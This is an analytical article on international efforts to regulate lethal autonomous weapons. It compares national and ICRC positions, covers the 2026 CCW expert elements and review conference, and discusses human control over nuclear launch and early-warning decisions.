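Russia calls human control an important part of complying with the law of war, but wants each state to choose the "forms and methods" of that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. In its statement, Russia doesn't name any decision that a person must make. If someone chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and software chose the propane tank, Russia could call that human control, although attacking a civilian petrol station may be unlawful whoever picks the aim point.

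Israel's delegate told the experts that people can exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Activation could then be the last human decision, as it is with the Harpy. Israel's stated rule is stricter for its recommendation software, which can't fire. The army describes this software as "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", according to The Cove, and says analysts must check each target.

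China supports a narrow ban. In working papers submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, nobody controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns to do things its makers didn't expect. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, which is the usual reading, any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. The officer's drone would too, because the officer chose the area. China wants other autonomous weapons to stay under human control, but doesn't specify which decisions that covers.

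Ukraine's reported ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack is the strictest of the five standards. A person has to give the final command, so the officer couldn't send the drone. But the public accounts of this ban come from reporters, soldiers and developers who don't quote a written rule, and it's unclear from them what a drone may do if it loses its link before that command.

### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

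The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't predict well enough, and those "designed or used to target humans directly" (ICRC, 2026). States could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit their targets, the area and duration of each use, and the number of attacks, and make sure people could supervise and stop them.

The proposal doesn't require a person to approve every target. The ICRC's delegate told the experts that the law of war requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon, so users have to be able to anticipate and limit those effects.

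The ICRC would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers, as targets. A tank hardly ever becomes a civilian object. A farmhouse is a lawful target while soldiers are using it but becomes civilian again when they leave, and a drone launched an hour earlier may not detect the change.

A time limit reduces mistakes, as a smaller search area does, even if the detector is no more accurate. Suppose a patrol of drones searches twenty square kilometres that contain 100 civilian vehicles, another 100 enter every hour, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of them. In six hours the drones would see 700 civilian vehicles and wrongly flag about seven, while in one hour they would see 200 and wrongly flag about two.

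This treaty would still allow Phalanx to defend ships against missiles, but it would ban weapons like the ten quadcopters that reportedly attacked soldiers near Chasiv Yar. US policy would allow such weapons if senior officials approved them, so the two standards differ most on weapons that select people as targets. The ICRC's case against these weapons is strong because no one has shown that a drone's camera can reliably tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is wounded or surrendering.

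The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. Nobody can predict which truck a searching drone will hit, but its users may have a good estimate of how many civilian vehicles it is likely to hit in a given area. The ban would have to specify which kind of prediction matters and how large an error makes a weapon unpredictable.

### The American case for guidance

The United States argues that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it proposed a non-binding document to help states apply existing law. States could use it without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice change. The United States also argues in the paper that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if forces use it properly, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on the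 official conference documents.

Existing law already covers much of what the ICRC wants to ban, since it prohibits weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. But each state decides, usually in secret, whether its own weapon complies with the law. Under a ban on weapons that target people, outsiders examining a wrecked weapon would have to determine whether it was designed to target people, which is much simpler than judging whether a foreign officer's unpublished assessment was reasonable.

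The proposed timetables weaken the argument about speed. The United States wanted five years for the work, with a first version by the end of 2029, while supporters of a treaty wanted a draft in 2027. Ratification would take longer, but states that already agree could follow a treaty's terms before it takes effect.

A more serious objection is that a treaty protocol binds only the states that join it. One without the United States, Russia, China and Israel would not cover many of the most advanced weapons, and might put its members at a disadvantage against neighbours who stayed out. In 2024 Japan argued for "effective rules" that included the leading military powers, rather than for legally binding ones. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before anyone had used them in war. It had 111 parties by May 2026. The precedent is encouraging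 but imperfect, because few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine are both trying to build drones that jamming can't stop.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025). The elements were meant for use in a later document, which might or might not be a treaty. The experts adopted the elements on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

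The agreed text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage targets without its operator stepping in, and that can cause death. The definition excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, the experts' Dutch chair put on record, before they adopted the text, that they understood classification to depend on what a system "is capable of doing", not on its intended purpose or main function. US policy classifies systems by intent, so an Altius drone that is able to attack without permission could count as semi-autonomous under US policy and autonomous under the Geneva text, even if its crew always keeps an operator in the loop. The drone could still fall under the text's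 exclusion when an operator picks the target and the moment of attack. The text would be clearer if it specified whether that exclusion applies to a type of weapon or only to a particular attack.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a category and the weapon finds its members, the weapon is autonomous. This closely matches the US directive, so a swarm that hunts any tank of a given model would be autonomous under both definitions.

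States argued at length about word order in the requirement for human control. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from December, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the final session the chair proposed "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because readers could take the older phrase to mean that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Britain also supported it. Portugal objected that control has to be human, and Greece and Canada preferred the old order but would accept the new one.

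One proposal would have required people to keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate said nobody could do that against missiles that arrive within seconds. This is true of the ship's crew with 15 seconds to decide, but the operator of a drone that searches a field for an hour has plenty of time, provided the link to the drone works. The experts could have treated the two cases separately, but they chose wording general enough for both.

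Under the text, states should use these weapons within a responsible human chain of command and suitably limit the types of target and the operation's scale, duration and area. People should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and responsibility for using a weapon can't pass to a machine.

These are weaker versions of the ICRC's restrictions. The text sets no maximum area or time and contains neither of the two bans. During the final session, the ICRC argued that every listed measure was a minimum, while Canada did not consider them existing obligations or a set that states must apply in full. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final version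 no longer refers to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

Türkiye joined the consensus but stated that it understood every "must" in the text as referring only to a state's existing obligations, and that the references to control and human judgment create no new standard. Other governments could read the text the same way. The text's main value is probably its definition of an autonomous weapon, because Russia, China, Israel and the United States all let it pass and will now find it harder to argue that the term is undefined.

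### Whether the elements reach Maven

The elements cover weapons, so software that only recommends a target falls outside them. If an officer reads Maven's ranked list, picks the launcher and tells a battery when to fire, a person has chosen the target and the timing. The measures against biased data and automation bias don't apply to that software either, although misplaced trust in a recommendation probably contributed to the strike on Minab.

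As under the US directive, that could change once a force connects the software to a launcher, because the definition includes "technological components".

A system that fires after a single tap is harder to classify. The chair's explanation requires that people "have themselves determined" the group of targets. An officer who studied the video has clearly done so, but one who takes five seconds to accept the fortieth recommendation of the hour has approved a target that software determined, so a strict reader could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. Most governments would probably reject that reading, since it would classify many of their existing systems as autonomous weapons whenever operators approved targets quickly. The next round of talks could settle the point by defining how much a person has to know about a target to have chosen it.

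### The vote in New York and the mandate from Geneva

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, called on the parties to the CCW to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier the committee had asked the parties only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

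The resolution couldn't force the CCW to act. The General Assembly decides by majority, but the CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop them. They met in Geneva from 16 November for their review conference, which takes place about every five years. By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one.

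Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed a new protocol on a tight schedule. The table compares their proposal with the others and with the decision.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
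| Option in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Document of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference ended at about 4:45 a.m. on Saturday 21 November without ever adopting its agenda. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". According to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates spent part of the night huddled around the Russian representative, amending the text.

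The experts have two years to write a document that explains how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states can carry it out. They must also recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one, which only required elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The experts meet next from 1 to 5 March 2027.

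Both reactions are reasonable, but the decision does little to overcome the main obstacle, which is that the experts must adopt their report by consensus. Any government that rejected negotiations in November can therefore also block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. The consensus rule gives opponents of a treaty a reason to keep talking, since the CCW can't produce one against their will, and supporters a reason to accept weak wording, since they would otherwise get nothing.

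Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions after CCW talks had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include both of the ICRC's proposed bans and have more than 100 members, but the countries whose weapons worry its supporters most would probably not join.

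### People decide on nuclear weapons, but with what information?

Governments have come much closer to agreement on nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment in a 2022 joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

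If a president orders a launch because software has wrongly reported an attack, a human has still made the decision, so the launch would not violate the Lima statement. The 2022 promise also covers the information that reaches the president, but it doesn't exclude AI from early warning, because a person can be involved by checking what the software reports.

American law is similarly limited. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action, but it doesn't create an offence. The Senate committee's stalled draft of the 2027 act would go further by banning AI launch decisions.

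In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it, which suggests that a binding agreement on those systems, with inspections, is a long way off. Their votes don't mean that either wants a machine to order a launch, since a government can support human control and still object to the UN examining its command systems.

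A nuclear state loses very little by keeping the launch decision with people, because no leader wants to give it up. Early warning is a more tempting use for AI. Satellites and radars produce more data than people can monitor, and a land-based missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Software that recognised a false alarm a few minutes sooner would give a president more time to decide.

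On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov used knowledge that was not built into the warning system. An officer who receives only an AI's conclusion and a confidence score of 0.99 may have less information for judging whether the conclusion is right.

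Base rates make the problem worse. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years and a real attack comes once every thousand. In a thousand years there would be about 100 false alarms and one real alarm, so each alarm would have roughly a 1 percent chance of being real. If AI cut false alarms to one per century, there would be ten for each real attack, and the chance would rise to about 9 percent. Most alarms would still be false, and after decades without one, the officers on duty might be much more likely to believe the next.
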